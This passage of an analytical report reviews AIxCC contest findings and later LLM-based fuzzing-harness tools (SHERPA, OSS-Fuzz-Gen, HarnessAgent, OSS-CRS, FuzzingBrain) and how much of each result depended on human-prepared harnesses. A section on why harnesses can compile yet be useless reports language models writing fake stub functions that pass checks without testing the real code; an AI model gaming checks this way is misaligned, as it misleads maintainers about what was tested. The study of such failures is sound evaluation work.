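After the contest, the Open Source Security Foundation asked the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges security reviews of open-source software, to help resolve the real bugs. OSTIF chose Ada Logics, a company with long fuzzing experience, to check the bugs before anyone contacted a maintainer. Woeste, of OSTIF, reports that Ada Logics reproduced all 27 candidates after several rounds of testing.

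This is a good result for the systems. Open-source maintainers receive many reports of bugs that don't exist, so a list of bugs that can all be reproduced is much more useful to them. The result is partly due to the rules, which required a crashing input for every PoV.

Some findings fell outside the project's threat model, which is its developers' statement of what they treat as a security problem, even when the crash could be reproduced. POI's threat model excludes every finding that amounts to an exception. Java signals memory exhaustion and stack overflow through the same mechanism, so a maintainer could reasonably exclude those too. That reading would also exclude some of the flaws that the organisers planted in POI.

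OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27 bugs, but the project's developers had not fixed it, evidently for some reason other than a lack of bug reports. For this bug, the finalist system repeated what an ordinary fuzzer had done with the same kind of setup.

Projects had also changed some of the faulty code before Ada Logics reproduced the issues. Some of these changes were the early fixes that Woeste attributes to the contest's harnesses, which the projects had received before triage began.

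She does not say how many of the 27 findings fell into each of these groups, so nobody outside the process can tell how many were both new to the maintainers and security flaws under the project's own rules. The number is smaller than 27, but it could be 20 or 10.

Woeste concludes that a system should read a project's documentation and check its findings against the threat model before reporting them. A language model ought to be well suited to this. The contest gave teams no reason to build such a check, because an exception that POI's maintainers would dismiss counted as much as a flaw they would fix the same day.

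### What the early fixes suggest about the harnesses

The early fixes come close to a natural experiment. In the contest, a harness and a finalist system together found a bug. Later, if Woeste is right, the project had the harness without the finalist system, and somebody found the same bug again. For those bugs, the missing part was the harness. A developer who had written the same harness a year earlier and left an ordinary fuzzer running would probably have found them without a language model.

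The evidence has gaps. Woeste says only that this explanation is likely, and developers may have fixed some of the bugs by chance while making other changes. The finalist systems also found the bugs first, within a limit of 6 or 12 hours. And the inference covers only the bugs that were found again, not those that stayed hidden until Ada Logics reported them, which may have been harder to find.

It also suggests that at least some of the harnesses were new to the projects that received them. The significance of a find depends heavily on how long other people have been running the same harness.

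Some invented numbers show how different. Suppose ordinary fuzzing hits a particular flaw once in every *T* hours of processor time on average, with the same chance in each hour. Then the probability of finding it within *t* hours is

P = 1 − e<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup>.

A system that runs one harness on 16 processor cores for 12 hours uses 192 core-hours. If the harness is new, the code may still contain easy flaws, such as one with *T* = 50. The chance of finding that flaw is 1 − e<sup>−3.84</sup>, or about 98%. Suppose instead that OSS-Fuzz has already run the harness for 20,000 core-hours. The easy flaw will already have been found, and a flaw that remains will typically have a *T* of 20,000 or more. Another 192 core-hours of the same fuzzing would find it about 1% of the time.

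A finalist system that finds a flaw through a years-old harness has probably done something that ordinary fuzzing does not do, while one that finds a flaw through a new harness may not have. A find through an old harness could still be luck, because a large project could hold a hundred well-hidden flaws, and plain fuzzing with a 1% chance of finding each would find one on average.

Zhang and colleagues don't say when each project joined OSS-Fuzz, so sorting the bugs by that date has to rely on indirect evidence.

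Woeste names six affected projects: curl, shadowsocks-libev, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, Little CMS and Mongoose. Zhang and colleagues also list Wireshark, PDFBox and POI, and Carney adds systemd in his slides. Together they name ten projects, the same number as in Zhang and colleagues' total, although the two sets may not match exactly.

| Project | Language | Harnesses | Signs of earlier fuzzing |
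|---|---|---|---|
| systemd | C | 47 | Strong: two planted flaws re-create bugs from OSS-Fuzz reports |
| curl | C | 17 | Strong: its developers publish their own harness |
| Apache POI | Java | 17 | Fairly strong: Allison thought that fuzzing had probably found one of his planted flaws before |
| Wireshark | C | 47 | Moderate: a large set of harnesses |
| Little CMS (colour management) | C | 15 | Moderate: a large set of harnesses |
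| PDFBox | Java | 6 | Weak |
| Mongoose (embedded networking) | C | 1 | None |
| shadowsocks-libev | C | 1 | None |
| HertzBeat (system monitoring) | Java | 1 | None |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | Java | 1 | None; possibly added for the contest |

The number of harnesses alone is a poor measure of how much a project had been fuzzed. The widely used dav1d had only one, and somebody could have written fifteen for Little CMS in the month before the contest. Still, the four projects at the bottom of the table seem the most likely to be code that few people had fuzzed, and all four are on Woeste's list.

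The buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark are in the upper part of the table, so the most serious type of bug seems to have come from projects with a long history of fuzzing. This is the strongest evidence in the final that the systems could find bugs OSS-Fuzz had missed.

An old project can still have a new harness. The POI harness for the file-extraction tool may be an example, since the code needed small modifications for "the competition harness", according to AIxCC's notes. Google's find in OpenSSL showed how much a new harness can matter. Old projects also contain new code. One of the curl challenges used a version from 28 May 2025, a month before the round, and a bug added that spring would have survived weeks of fuzzing rather than years.

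The plain-fuzzer baseline doesn't help much with this question, though it was very useful for the planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run as soon as it had found all the flaws the organisers had planted for that harness. HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization had no planted flaws, so the baseline did not cover them. Running a plain fuzzer on the harnesses that led to the 25 real flaws would take few resources and would show directly which flaws needed more than a harness and a plain fuzzer to find.

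### The challenges with no planted flaw

These are the twelve challenges that, in Zhang and colleagues' detailed list, served only as places to look for zero-days, although their text mentions eight:

| | Projects |
|---|---|
| Full scans (7) | nDPI, OpenSSL, dcm4che, Dicoogle, healthcare-data-harmonization, HertzBeat, jsoup |
| Delta scans (5) | curl, FreeRDP, libavif, Little CMS, Mongoose |

Twelve is very probably the right figure, because the planted flaws in the other 36 challenges add up to 33 in full scans and 30 in delta scans, the totals the paper gives elsewhere. The figure of eight doesn't match the list even if it refers only to delta scans, since the list has five of those.

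The delta scans in this group have much larger diffs than the ones with planted flaws. The smallest diff, for libavif, has 3,232 changed lines, and the one for Mongoose has more than a million. Diffs of that size help a language model much less than short ones do, so these five challenges are closer to full scans.

Five of the six projects on Woeste's list had a challenge of this kind. The real flaws in curl, Little CMS and Mongoose could also have turned up in one of their other challenges. HertzBeat and healthcare-data-harmonization had no other challenge, so their bugs must have come from the full scans with nothing planted. Each of these two projects had a single harness.

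By contrast, nDPI and OpenSSL are not on the list, although they had 55 and 30 harnesses. This fits the idea that bugs were easier to find in code that had been fuzzed little before. The sample is small, though, and jsoup, dcm4che and Dicoogle, which had only one or two harnesses each, are also missing from the list.

These twelve challenges also show why the zero-day results can't produce a success rate. The organisers knew that the other 36 contained 63 flaws, so they could count the nine that the systems missed. Nobody knows how many real flaws OpenSSL contained that week. The systems found none, which could mean that they missed, say, ten or that the OpenSSL harnesses couldn't reach any.

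### The public claims

In its announcement, DARPA carefully described the 18 as "real, non-synthetic vulnerabilities" and disclosed that maintainers had patched one of them in parallel. Other accounts went a little further. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reported 18 "real zero-day vulnerabilities", and the ACTION AI Institute, whose research contributed to Shellphish's system, called them previously unknown flaws. That description cannot be quite right for the one the maintainers had found themselves, and the disclosure process later showed that OSS-Fuzz had reported another.

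The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, advertises six zero-days on its website. Its system alone found two of them, one in C and one in Java, and other teams also found the remaining four. The site lists the six among 28 vulnerabilities "in real-world projects". The projects are real, but the organisers presumably planted the other 22 flaws.

All seven teams found at least one real flaw, which DARPA lists among the highlights. This is impressive because it suggests that the approach's success did not depend on one team's design. It also suggests that some of the flaws were easy to find, since the slides credit even Lacrosse, which had only one correct PoV, with a real-world discovery.

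DARPA's case for the value of the finds rests on the patches as well as the count. The systems produced 11 patches for the original 18 flaws. All 11 were for Java projects, which left the six C flaws unpatched. According to the slides, three of the patches came without a PoV, so a system had apparently analyzed those flaws well enough to repair them without first producing a crash. Zhang and colleagues' later figure is 12 patched out of 25. This seems to me the strongest part of the argument, because a bug report with a working fix is much more useful to a maintainer with little time than the report alone.

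DARPA also compared the average cost of a competition task, about $152, with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But Carney's slides define a successful task as a PoV, a patch, an assessment of a static-analysis report or a bundle linking such items, whereas a bounty pays for one new flaw that matters to the company. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $14,000 for each of the 25 real flaws. This overstates the price per zero-day because the money also paid for finding and patching the planted flaws, but it also leaves out the cost of the builds and harnesses that people had prepared and the work that Ada Logics did afterwards.

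A speaker on DARPA's podcast recalled that many specialists had expected traditional program analysis to win the contest, but changed their minds as they saw how much the AI systems added. The results for planted flaws in Java support their later view. The real flaws are not evidence either way, because nobody has published which technique found each one.

The claims about health care are the least supported. According to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, the teams demonstrated that autonomous systems can secure the open-source software that American health care depends on. Hospitals do rely on general-purpose software such as OpenSSL and curl, but the final included only three projects that Zhang and colleagues classify as health care software. The organisers planted no flaws in those three, so the 86% success rate includes no medical software. Only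 one of them, healthcare-data-harmonization, is on Woeste's list of affected projects.

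## Challenges without harnesses and the SHERPA harness generator

Every result discussed so far comes from code supplied with at least one harness. The organisers also included five challenges without harnesses in the final, and these were the closest the contest came to testing systems on unprepared software. Zhang and colleagues name the five projects in a note but exclude them from their analysis.

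| Project | Language | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| FreeRTOS kernel | C | Schedules tasks on small devices such as sensors and controllers |
| lwIP | C | Connects small devices to the internet |
| OpenSSL | C | Encrypts network traffic |
| jt808 | Java | Exchanges data with tracking units in vehicles |
| sms4j | Java | Sends text messages through various providers |

Four of these projects appeared nowhere else in the final, while OpenSSL also had a scored challenge with 30 harnesses. That is why Carney's slides give 28 repositories and 53 challenges for the final, although only 24 repositories and 48 challenges were scored.

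Without a harness, a system first has to decide what an attacker can control. This is fairly obvious for lwIP, since anyone on the network can send it a packet. It is harder for the FreeRTOS kernel because most calls to it come from the device's own software, which an attacker may be unable to influence. sms4j mainly sends messages, so the outside data might be a phone number that a user typed or a reply from a provider's server.

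### Rules and incentives

DARPA made these challenges voluntary and gave no points for them. A field in the task message marked a challenge as unharnessed, and the organisers never ran one alongside a scored challenge. Systems could send any output to an unscored endpoint, a separate address on the organisers' server. Teams could also use this endpoint during scored challenges, for example to submit a new harness for code that the supplied ones did not reach.

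The rules did not define a good answer to a challenge without a harness. A system might have submitted a harness, a crash from its own harness, or a note about a suspicious function, and the organisers could not have scored these automatically as they did PoVs.

The five challenges probably still came with a working build. DARPA promised tooling to build the code with every challenge, and Zhang and colleagues write that all the challenges in the final were based on OSS-Fuzz. If the builds were supplied, even this part of the contest tested whether a system could write a harness but not whether it could get an unfamiliar project to compile.

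DARPA set aside no separate budget for writing harnesses. Most teams left more than half of their money unspent, so the bigger obstacle was probably the engineering time they would have needed beforehand. Carney's slides show that Trail of Bits finished second with 219.35 points and won $3 million, while Theori finished third with 210.68 and won $1.5 million. A single flaw that a system found, patched and correctly linked could earn up to 12 points, more than the gap between them. A month spent making a system more reliable could therefore have decided second place, whereas writing harnesses could not earn any points.

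### What the teams submitted

The clearest sign that a team prepared for these challenges comes from FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 strategies that relied on language models, including `generate_fuzzer`, which was for unharnessed challenges in C, C++ and Java. The paper classes it as a way of producing PoVs, so it presumably wrote a harness and then used it to look for a crash. The paper reports 28 vulnerabilities in total, the same as the team's number of correct PoVs in scored challenges, which suggests that `generate_fuzzer` found none of them.

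One component of Theori's system could have worked without a harness. According to Theori, a language model read the code one function at a time or in groups of related files, and found several bugs that traditional techniques had missed. It also raised many false alarms. In a scored challenge, the system could test a suspected bug by trying to crash a harness, but in an unharnessed challenge it could only have listed suspected bugs.

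Zhang and colleagues' comparison of how the seven systems produced PoVs has no entry for writing harnesses. This is weak evidence that the others did not try to write them, because the comparison covers only challenges that came with harnesses.

There seem to be no published results for any of the five challenges. DARPA had intended to include the teams' work on them in the competition archive, but AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* lists no results for unharnessed challenges. It has the seven systems, the organisers' server software, the scoring program and a tool for browsing the challenges. In slides, Carney promised challenge data and telemetry (the systems' activity logs) for October 2025, once maintainers had dealt with the real flaws. Zhang and colleagues, writing later, say the official database had still not been released, so the results may yet appear.

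DARPA also said that teams might receive recognition for unscored research. The slides list 14 light-hearted awards, such as fastest score and longest patch, but none for an unharnessed challenge. If a system had used its own harness to find a serious flaw in the FreeRTOS kernel, the organisers would probably have wanted to mention it. But they prepared the slides only about five weeks after the round, and might not have reviewed the unscored submissions by then.

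Silence under these incentives is poor evidence that the systems were unable to do the task. Suppose that half of all teams could write useful harnesses, but only one in ten of those would bother to submit anything for no points. Then the probability that a silent team was able to do it is

P(able | silent) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47,

compared with 0.5 before anyone knew whether the team had submitted. These numbers are invented, but the result stays close to 0.5 as long as few capable teams would have taken part. It also assumes that the public would know about every submission, which is not the case here.

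In a two-week run in 2026, the finalist team FuzzingBrain generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries that the Chrome browser uses. This result doesn't show what the team's 2025 system could do, because both the method and the available models had changed.

### How SHERPA works

When DARPA announced the winners in August 2025, it also released SHERPA (Security Harness Engineering for Robust Program Analysis), a separate program for writing harnesses. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Kudu Dynamics, the company that helped run the final. SHERPA was not a competitor and was released after the scored round.

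CyberSecAI's *DARPA AI Cyber Challenge Tools Comparison* gives the fullest description of SHERPA's stages. ChatGPT wrote this page, apparently from SHERPA's documentation. The page contains at least one mistake, placing a contributor named Matt Lehman at Trail of Bits, whereas Zhang and colleagues' paper lists a Matthew Lehman at Kudu Dynamics. Its description of the stages largely agrees with Yang and colleagues' shorter one.

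SHERPA starts from a project already in OSS-Fuzz and looks for code that the existing harnesses do not run. Within that code it chooses entry points, the functions where outside data first enters the program. In a web server, for example, it would prefer the function that handles a whole request over a helper that reads one header. A coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, then writes a harness for the chosen function and tries to compile it. If compilation fails, the agent reads the error messages, edits the harness and tries again.

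Once the harness compiles, SHERPA runs a fuzzer on it. A language model then discards crashes that seem to come from a mistake in the harness or from a situation that could not occur in practice. For each remaining crash, SHERPA produces the input that causes it, an explanation and advice on a fix.

According to CyberSecAI, SHERPA's developers collected at least 127 crashes this way. The filter kept 27, and 18 of those were real bugs. They included memory errors, excessive memory use, and other flaws that could make a program stop or slow down. DARPA also first reported 18 zero-days from the final, but the matching number is a coincidence.

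About two-thirds of the crashes that passed the filter were real, which would make the reports much more useful to a maintainer than raw fuzzer output. The figures don't show how many real bugs the filter discarded among the other 100 crashes. They also omit the cost of the work and the number of functions SHERPA attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate for harness writing.

Only 14% of the 127 original crashes were confirmed bugs, which is a little surprising. Entry points are chosen because an attacker can reach them, so most crashes there should matter. Many of the crashes may have been repeats of the same fault.

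### An independent test

Yang and colleagues tested SHERPA and two other systems on 85 functions from 29 C projects in OSS-Fuzz. Each system had three attempts per function. To count as a success, a harness had to compile, call the real function, run for 60 seconds without crashing, reach new code during that time, and pass a check that it used the function correctly.

SHERPA succeeded for 9 of the 85 functions (11%). Sometimes the agent reused the project's old harness instead of writing a new one, and sometimes it could not fix build errors within the allowed number of retries. It also spent a lot of time searching the project for files it needed, because SHERPA did not give it examples of how other code called the function. The other two systems did far better. Both follow a fixed sequence of steps and supply some of this information in advance.

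The researchers then ran a larger test with 243 functions, one from each of 65 C and 178 C++ projects. They added their own system, HarnessAgent, and a simple baseline in which a language model wrote a harness and saw only the error messages. These are the shares of functions for which each method succeeded within three attempts:

| Method | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | 18% | 25% |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen (Google) | 55% | 54% |
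| Model with error messages only | 60% | 55% |
| HarnessAgent | 88% | 81% |

The language model is probably not the main reason for SHERPA's low score, since the simple baseline succeeded two to three times as often. The test may still have been unfair to SHERPA, which is designed to choose its own targets but here had to write harnesses for functions that someone else had picked, many of which may not have been entry points. A harness that found a real bug in its first minute would also have failed, because every early crash counted as the harness's fault under the rules. The researchers were also comparing SHERPA with a system they had built themselves.

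Even so, the test is a useful check on the 18 confirmed bugs, because a tool can find real bugs with the harnesses that work and still fail on most of the functions it is given.

### Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen

Google had started this line of work two years earlier. In August 2023, Google (2023) described an experiment that used a tool called Fuzz Introspector to find poorly tested code in an OSS-Fuzz project, then asked a language model to write a harness for it. Google's reason was that maintainers are often volunteers who can't be expected to write a complete set of harnesses. The experiment grew into OSS-Fuzz-Gen, the system behind the 26 vulnerabilities that Google announced in 2024. According to Google (2024), the largest improvement for a single project at that point was from 77 tested lines of code to 5,434.

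Amusuo and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, describe a later version that divides the work among several agents. One writes the first harness, using a compiler and a search tool for the project's code. After the system runs the harness, a second agent looks for code it missed, and a third uses a debugger to judge whether any crash comes from the project or the harness. A fourth improves the harness based on their findings. The cycle repeats until the system finds what it classifies as a real bug, stops reaching new code, or reaches its round limit. By 2025 it had found 30 previously unknown bugs, and each harness cost less than a dollar.

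OSS-Fuzz-Gen chooses targets in nearly the opposite way from SHERPA. It looks for functions with little test coverage, which are often deep inside a project, far from where outside data enters. A fuzzer that starts at an entry point may take a very long time to reach such a function, or never reach it, while a harness can call it directly. The disadvantage is that a direct call skips all the checks that normally run first.

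As a result, the system produces many false alarms. In a test with 1,555 functions, Amusuo and colleagues recorded 4,835 crashes, and the system itself classed 70% of them as false. They then added an agent that traces a function's callers back to the start of the program to see whether real use could cause the crash. This cut reported crashes by a further 57–61%. Giving the model explicit rules for calling each function correctly reduced crashes by only 2–8%. Filtering out bad crashes afterwards seems to have been much easier than writing harnesses that avoid them.

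Yang and colleagues' figure of 55% for OSS-Fuzz-Gen may be too low for this version. They describe OSS-Fuzz-Gen as responding to compiler errors with a fixed set of rules, so they may have tested an earlier or simpler version.

### HarnessAgent's results and the help it received

HarnessAgent gives its language model tools to look up any definition, header file or example of a function's use while writing a harness. HarnessAgent also sorts compilation errors by cause, so the model doesn't keep rewriting a correct harness when the fault is in the build settings. The model cost about 22 cents per successful harness, compared with 6 cents for OSS-Fuzz-Gen.

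The researchers then fuzzed each harness for an hour. In about 75% of cases, the fuzzer reached the intended function and kept finding new code in it. HarnessAgent had succeeded for about 202 of the 243 functions (83%), so roughly 150 of the 243 (62%) ended up with a harness that achieved this. That 62% is about twice the 30% in the invented example near the start of the report, but that example began with a bare repository.

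HarnessAgent had much more than that, since it required a project with a working build script and at least one harness. It compiled each new harness by temporarily substituting it for an existing one. If that failed, it tried replacing other existing harnesses, in case their build settings suited the new one better. The model could also read the existing harnesses to learn which header files to include.

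The test set also left out the hardest cases. The researchers began with 336 projects, all of which already had build scripts, and removed those that still would not build, along with functions that were unsuitable for other reasons. The 83% therefore excludes build failures.

HarnessAgent's search for real bugs better shows what this kind of system can do for a prepared project. The researchers ran it on current versions of 11 libraries, with a language model choosing up to 300 security-relevant functions in each. By their per-library figures, the system wrote working harnesses for 1,854 of the 2,261 functions (82%). Fuzzing with each harness for an hour found 15 new bugs, including eight buffer overflows, and produced 43 false alarms. At 22 cents per harness, the model would have cost about $400, or $27 per bug. That excludes computing time for the 1,854 hours of fuzzing and the work of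 sorting 58 crashes by hand.

Fewer systems start without an existing setup. One is *OverHAuL* (2025), which takes a link to a repository and generates harnesses from the library's code alone. Its developer tested it on ten open-source C libraries, a much smaller set than the others used. Libraries are also relatively easy because they are written for other programs to call and often come with examples of how to call them. A harness for the FreeRTOS kernel would also have to replace the hardware the kernel runs on.

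General-purpose models have since become better at this. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how the company asked an OpenAI model to find a dangerous class of bug in zlib, a widely used compression library, without telling it how. The model built its own fuzzing tools, on the grounds that rereading such a thoroughly reviewed library would waste effort. Trail of Bits says it will publish the harness and findings once the flaws are fixed. The model chose to write a harness and did so by itself, which none of the finalist systems had to do. But zlib is small and famous, and the model's training data probably included many programs that use it, including public harnesses.

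### Why a harness can compile and still be useless

All these systems use compilation as a first test, but a harness that compiles may not test anything. A language model that can't work out how to call the real function sometimes writes a fake one. For the invented image library from earlier, the harness might contain this:

```c
int img_decode_png(img_decoder *d, const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
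  return size > 8 ? 0 : -1;
}
```

The harness then calls this function instead of the library's decoder. It compiles, runs quickly and never crashes, so it would pass a simple check. In Yang and colleagues' first test, where the models had very little information about the project, 24 of the 61 DeepSeek V3.2 harnesses that passed the other checks contained fakes of this kind. Examples of real calls to the library function helped some models much more than others. With them, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from six fakes to none, while DeepSeek still produced 23.

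HarnessAgent rejects any harness that defines a function with the same name as its target. This check catches the example above but not a fake version of a helper function. In another of the researchers' examples, a model had to prepare a buffer for a function in BIND, the internet name server, and invented its own routine instead of calling BIND's. That harness failed to compile, but a more careful fake could have passed.

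A harness can also call the real function in a way that no correct program would. Amusuo and colleagues describe a function in LibRaw, a library for camera files, that expects a pointer to a finished description of an image, which contains sizes and the addresses of further data. A generated harness passed a pointer to a block of random bytes instead. The function read some of those bytes as an address and crashed when it tried to use that address. In normal use, other LibRaw code builds the description first, so the crash shows only that the harness skipped this step.

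Many of HarnessAgent's 43 false alarms had similar causes. Some harnesses called a function before the library was ready for it. Others released memory that the library still owned, which caused double frees. Harnesses for libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, produced nine false alarms and found no real bugs.

These mistakes are hard to spot because, as FuzzingBrain points out, a faulty harness still produces a sanitizer report with a believable list of function calls. A maintainer may spend hours on the report before discovering that no real program could cause the crash. FuzzingBrain also cites earlier studies that measured false-alarm rates as high as 94%.

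Even a correctly written harness may test a function that attackers can't influence. For example, a function might crash when its third argument is negative, but the only code that calls it always passes 16. FuzzingBrain treats choosing a target that attackers can reach as a judgement its system has to make before it writes any code. When the team earlier audited existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses, it could mostly rely on the people who had chosen the targets years before.

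Adding more restrictions to a harness can make it miss real bugs. If a model learns that a function normally receives at most 64 bytes, it may make the harness cut longer inputs to 64 bytes. That prevents false alarms, but it also hides the bug if the program never enforces the limit and an attacker can send more. Amusuo and colleagues kept a separate crash filter partly for this reason.

Finally, a harness may never reach the code it was meant to test. This happened with 12.5% of HarnessAgent's harnesses in the one-hour runs, although they had passed the earlier checks. For instance, the input might fail a format check every time, so the harness exits before it reaches the function. The log then contains no crashes, just as it would if the code were safe.

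Harnesses written by people can have such faults too. FuzzingBrain repaired some broken harnesses that were already in use, which revealed two library bugs. One had been in OpenSSL's code for DES, an old encryption method, for 25 years and let the program read past the end of its memory.

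## The finalist systems on other software after the contest

All seven finalist teams published their code, but few people outside the teams could run the systems on software that the contest's organisers had not prepared. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the seven codebases and found that every team had written its system for the contest's cloud, which no longer existed. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and over 40 terabytes of storage there. Three other teams had since released versions that run on a single machine, and a fourth had published instructions for running its system locally.

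### What OSS-CRS needs from a project

Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built OSS-CRS to replace that cloud. It runs other systems and finds no bugs itself. A user writes one configuration file listing the systems to run and each one's processors, memory and spending limit for language models. Three commands then set up the systems, compile the target project and start the search. Systems running together can exchange seeds, crashing inputs and patches through a shared folder.

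The target has to come with a Dockerfile, a build script and at least one harness, and the user names the harness to run. The project doesn't have to belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz service, so a company could write the same files for its private code and keep them to itself. But somebody has to write them, and Chin and colleagues put harness development for new projects outside the framework's scope.

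OpenSSF's current documentation describes two further options. In a harness-generation run, the user supplies the build files and the system writes the harness. In a source-only run, the user supplies only a folder of source code. OSS-CRS then doesn't build the project or specify which language or sanitizer to use, so the system has to do all the preparation. Atlantis has to compile its target before it can search, so it presumably couldn't search in a source-only run. Nobody seems to have published results for either option.

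### Atlantis on eight projects

Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding components to OSS-CRS in a little over eight person-days. They kept most of the fuzzers and language-model agents but dropped a component that computes inputs by solving the code's conditions as equations, which had compatibility problems across varied projects and had contributed only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

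Builds were a problem again, because code that relied on the tool versions and folder layouts always provided by the contest's machines often broke on other projects. Chin and colleagues dealt with this by building every target through its official OSS-Fuzz procedure, which made Atlantis more dependent on the setup that a project's maintainers already support.

For the first test, Chin and colleagues chose eight OSS-Fuzz projects in C, C++ and Java, with between 3,000 and nearly two million lines of code. Some had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, while others had been heavily fuzzed for years. The researchers selected projects that were widely used and important to security, and say they didn't favour those where they expected many bugs. Atlantis had 24 hours, 16 processor cores and $50 of language-model use for each project.

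It found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three and confirmed a fourth, and the other six reports were awaiting a response. Using the models cost at most $400, or $40 per bug, not counting computing or the people who reviewed every patch before sending it. In the final, Team Atlanta spent about $2,100 per scored challenge, though that figure includes computing.

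In August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at a conference, reporting 7 bugs in 6 projects, one of them of high severity. In their abstract, they don't explain the change. Maintainers may have rejected some reports that were still pending in March, or some bugs may have been duplicates. By August, Chin and colleagues had also ported components from every finalist system.

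Team Atlanta searched more widely and found more vulnerabilities, 25 in 16 projects, according to Diecks (2026) in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. The projects include PHP, the language behind many websites; U-Boot, which starts the operating system on many small devices; memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory; and the database Apache Ignite 3. Maintainers had fixed nine of the 25 and confirmed eight more, according to Woeste. Neither Diecks nor Woeste gives the time or money spent, or lists all 16 projects.

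Diecks also gives a reason to count only patches that maintainers have accepted. The OSS-CRS team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found that 20–40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check.

### FuzzingBrain's finds

In February 2026, FuzzingBrain's *Impact at a Glance* reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The projects included the printing system CUPS, the directory server OpenLDAP, and Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's tool for analysing compiled programs. A later FuzzingBrain update raises the total to 103 reports in 56 projects, with 70 confirmed.

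Two of the six CUPS entries among the 62 concern `fuzz_array` and `fuzz_ppd_gen_conflicts`, which look like the names of harnesses. If so, those two bugs were in the project's fuzzing code, where an attacker couldn't use them. Two other entries are an authentication bypass in curl and a flaw in the CUPS login process that can send a user to the wrong website. Neither would normally cause a crash, so neither would have earned credit under the contest's rules. A person or a language model presumably found them by reading the code, so they are among the few finds for which a harness may not have mattered. FuzzingBrain doesn't explain how it found them.

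The team has given two accounts of where its harnesses came from. In February, FuzzingBrain described using a language model to write harnesses for each target, and the project's home page, *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching*, credits AI-generated harnesses with finding bugs in all 26 projects. In the later update, the team says that most of the 62 came from auditing existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses, and that it then turned to generating harnesses. The later account is more believable because it makes the earlier results look less impressive, although it also makes the newer work look more original.

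The audit covered 586 harnesses and led to 53 proposed fixes. It uncovered the 25-year-old OpenSSL flaw and a memory leak in tidy-html5, which cleans up web pages. The OpenSSL flaw was almost certainly in the copy that the finalists searched in 2025, so repairing one harness exposed a flaw that all seven systems had missed.

### The rebuilt FuzzingBrain system

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of the team's system. The system takes an OSS-Fuzz project, works out which functions each harness can reach, and has language models look for suspicious code in those functions. The harness therefore still determines which code the models examine. A model then writes Python programs that produce test inputs, and a fuzzer alters the inputs that failed.

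They first tested it on the contest's 40 planted C flaws, where it found 36, compared with 14 for the original FuzzingBrain system. The 36 include the curl flaw that requires AES encryption, which no finalist had triggered, so the search itself had clearly improved. However, the researchers gave the system the right harness and sanitizer for every flaw, and the models may have learned something from published descriptions of the challenges. They also list complicated builds and missing dependencies among its remaining limitations.

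It found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 real software projects, on a budget of about $200 per project. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23. The same paper's abstract instead gives 29 vulnerabilities in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed. Many of the 41 also appear in the February list, so adding that list's total to this one would count them twice.

All the targets were either already in OSS-Fuzz or adapted to its format. The adapted ones would be especially useful for judging how the system handles unprepared software, but Sheng and colleagues don't identify them or say who adapted them.

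In one case, the system went beyond the harness it was given. The paper calls the target "Project A", but the details match simdutf, a library that converts text between Unicode formats. Its OSS-Fuzz harness called the ordinary conversion function, which sets aside enough memory for the result. The library also has a `_safe` version, in which the calling program provides the memory and states its size. The system marked the `_safe` functions as risky and wrote a new harness that gave them very little memory. Within 12 minutes, it confirmed that the code wrote output before checking whether there was room. The maintainers fixed the flaw within a week.

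Here the system apparently chose a neglected function and wrote the harness for it. These are two of the slow stages that the contest's organisers had done in advance. The system still had a working build and an older harness to learn from. It is unclear how much of this happened without human help, because Sheng and colleagues list no specialised agent for writing harnesses.

FuzzingBrain's two-week run on libraries used by Chrome better shows how often new harnesses lead to bugs. The 472 generated harnesses led to 30 vulnerability reports, about one for every 16 harnesses. Maintainers had confirmed 16 of the reports at the time of the update. The team discarded another 52 crashes after its own checks. Three of the reported flaws let an attacker disrupt openscreen, a library for streaming to televisions, without logging in, and its developers fixed all three.

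The FuzzingBrain team says it had moved to projects without good fuzzing coverage. That may be true of openscreen, but the targets also include SQLite and V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine), both of which people have fuzzed heavily for years. In those projects, the new harnesses may have reached little-tested code, as Google's did in OpenSSL. The team doesn't report how many attempted harnesses failed to compile or what the run cost.

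### 42-b3yond-6ug and the Linux kernel

Woeste credits 42-b3yond-6ug with 12 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and related components, and 10 in ordinary programs, including OpenLDAP and Mosquitto, which passes messages between connected devices. FuzzingBrain also reports flaws in OpenLDAP and names Mosquitto as a target, so the two teams may have found some of the same bugs.

The kernel findings could be the most informative results since the contest. The organisers had dropped Linux when they adopted the OSS-Fuzz format, so the team must have prepared the kernel for testing in some other way. It may have used Syzkaller, which relies on descriptions of system calls that serve some of the same purposes as a harness, or reused its own kernel work from the semifinal. Without knowing which parts people prepared, it's impossible to say how much the system contributed.

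### Where the harnesses came from

The table shows what the published accounts reveal about each group of finds.

| Software | System | Did a harness already exist? | Harness that led to the find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight projects in the first OSS-CRS test | Atlantis | Yes | Apparently the existing ones |
| PHP, U-Boot, memcached, Apache Ignite 3 | Atlantis | Unknown | Unknown |
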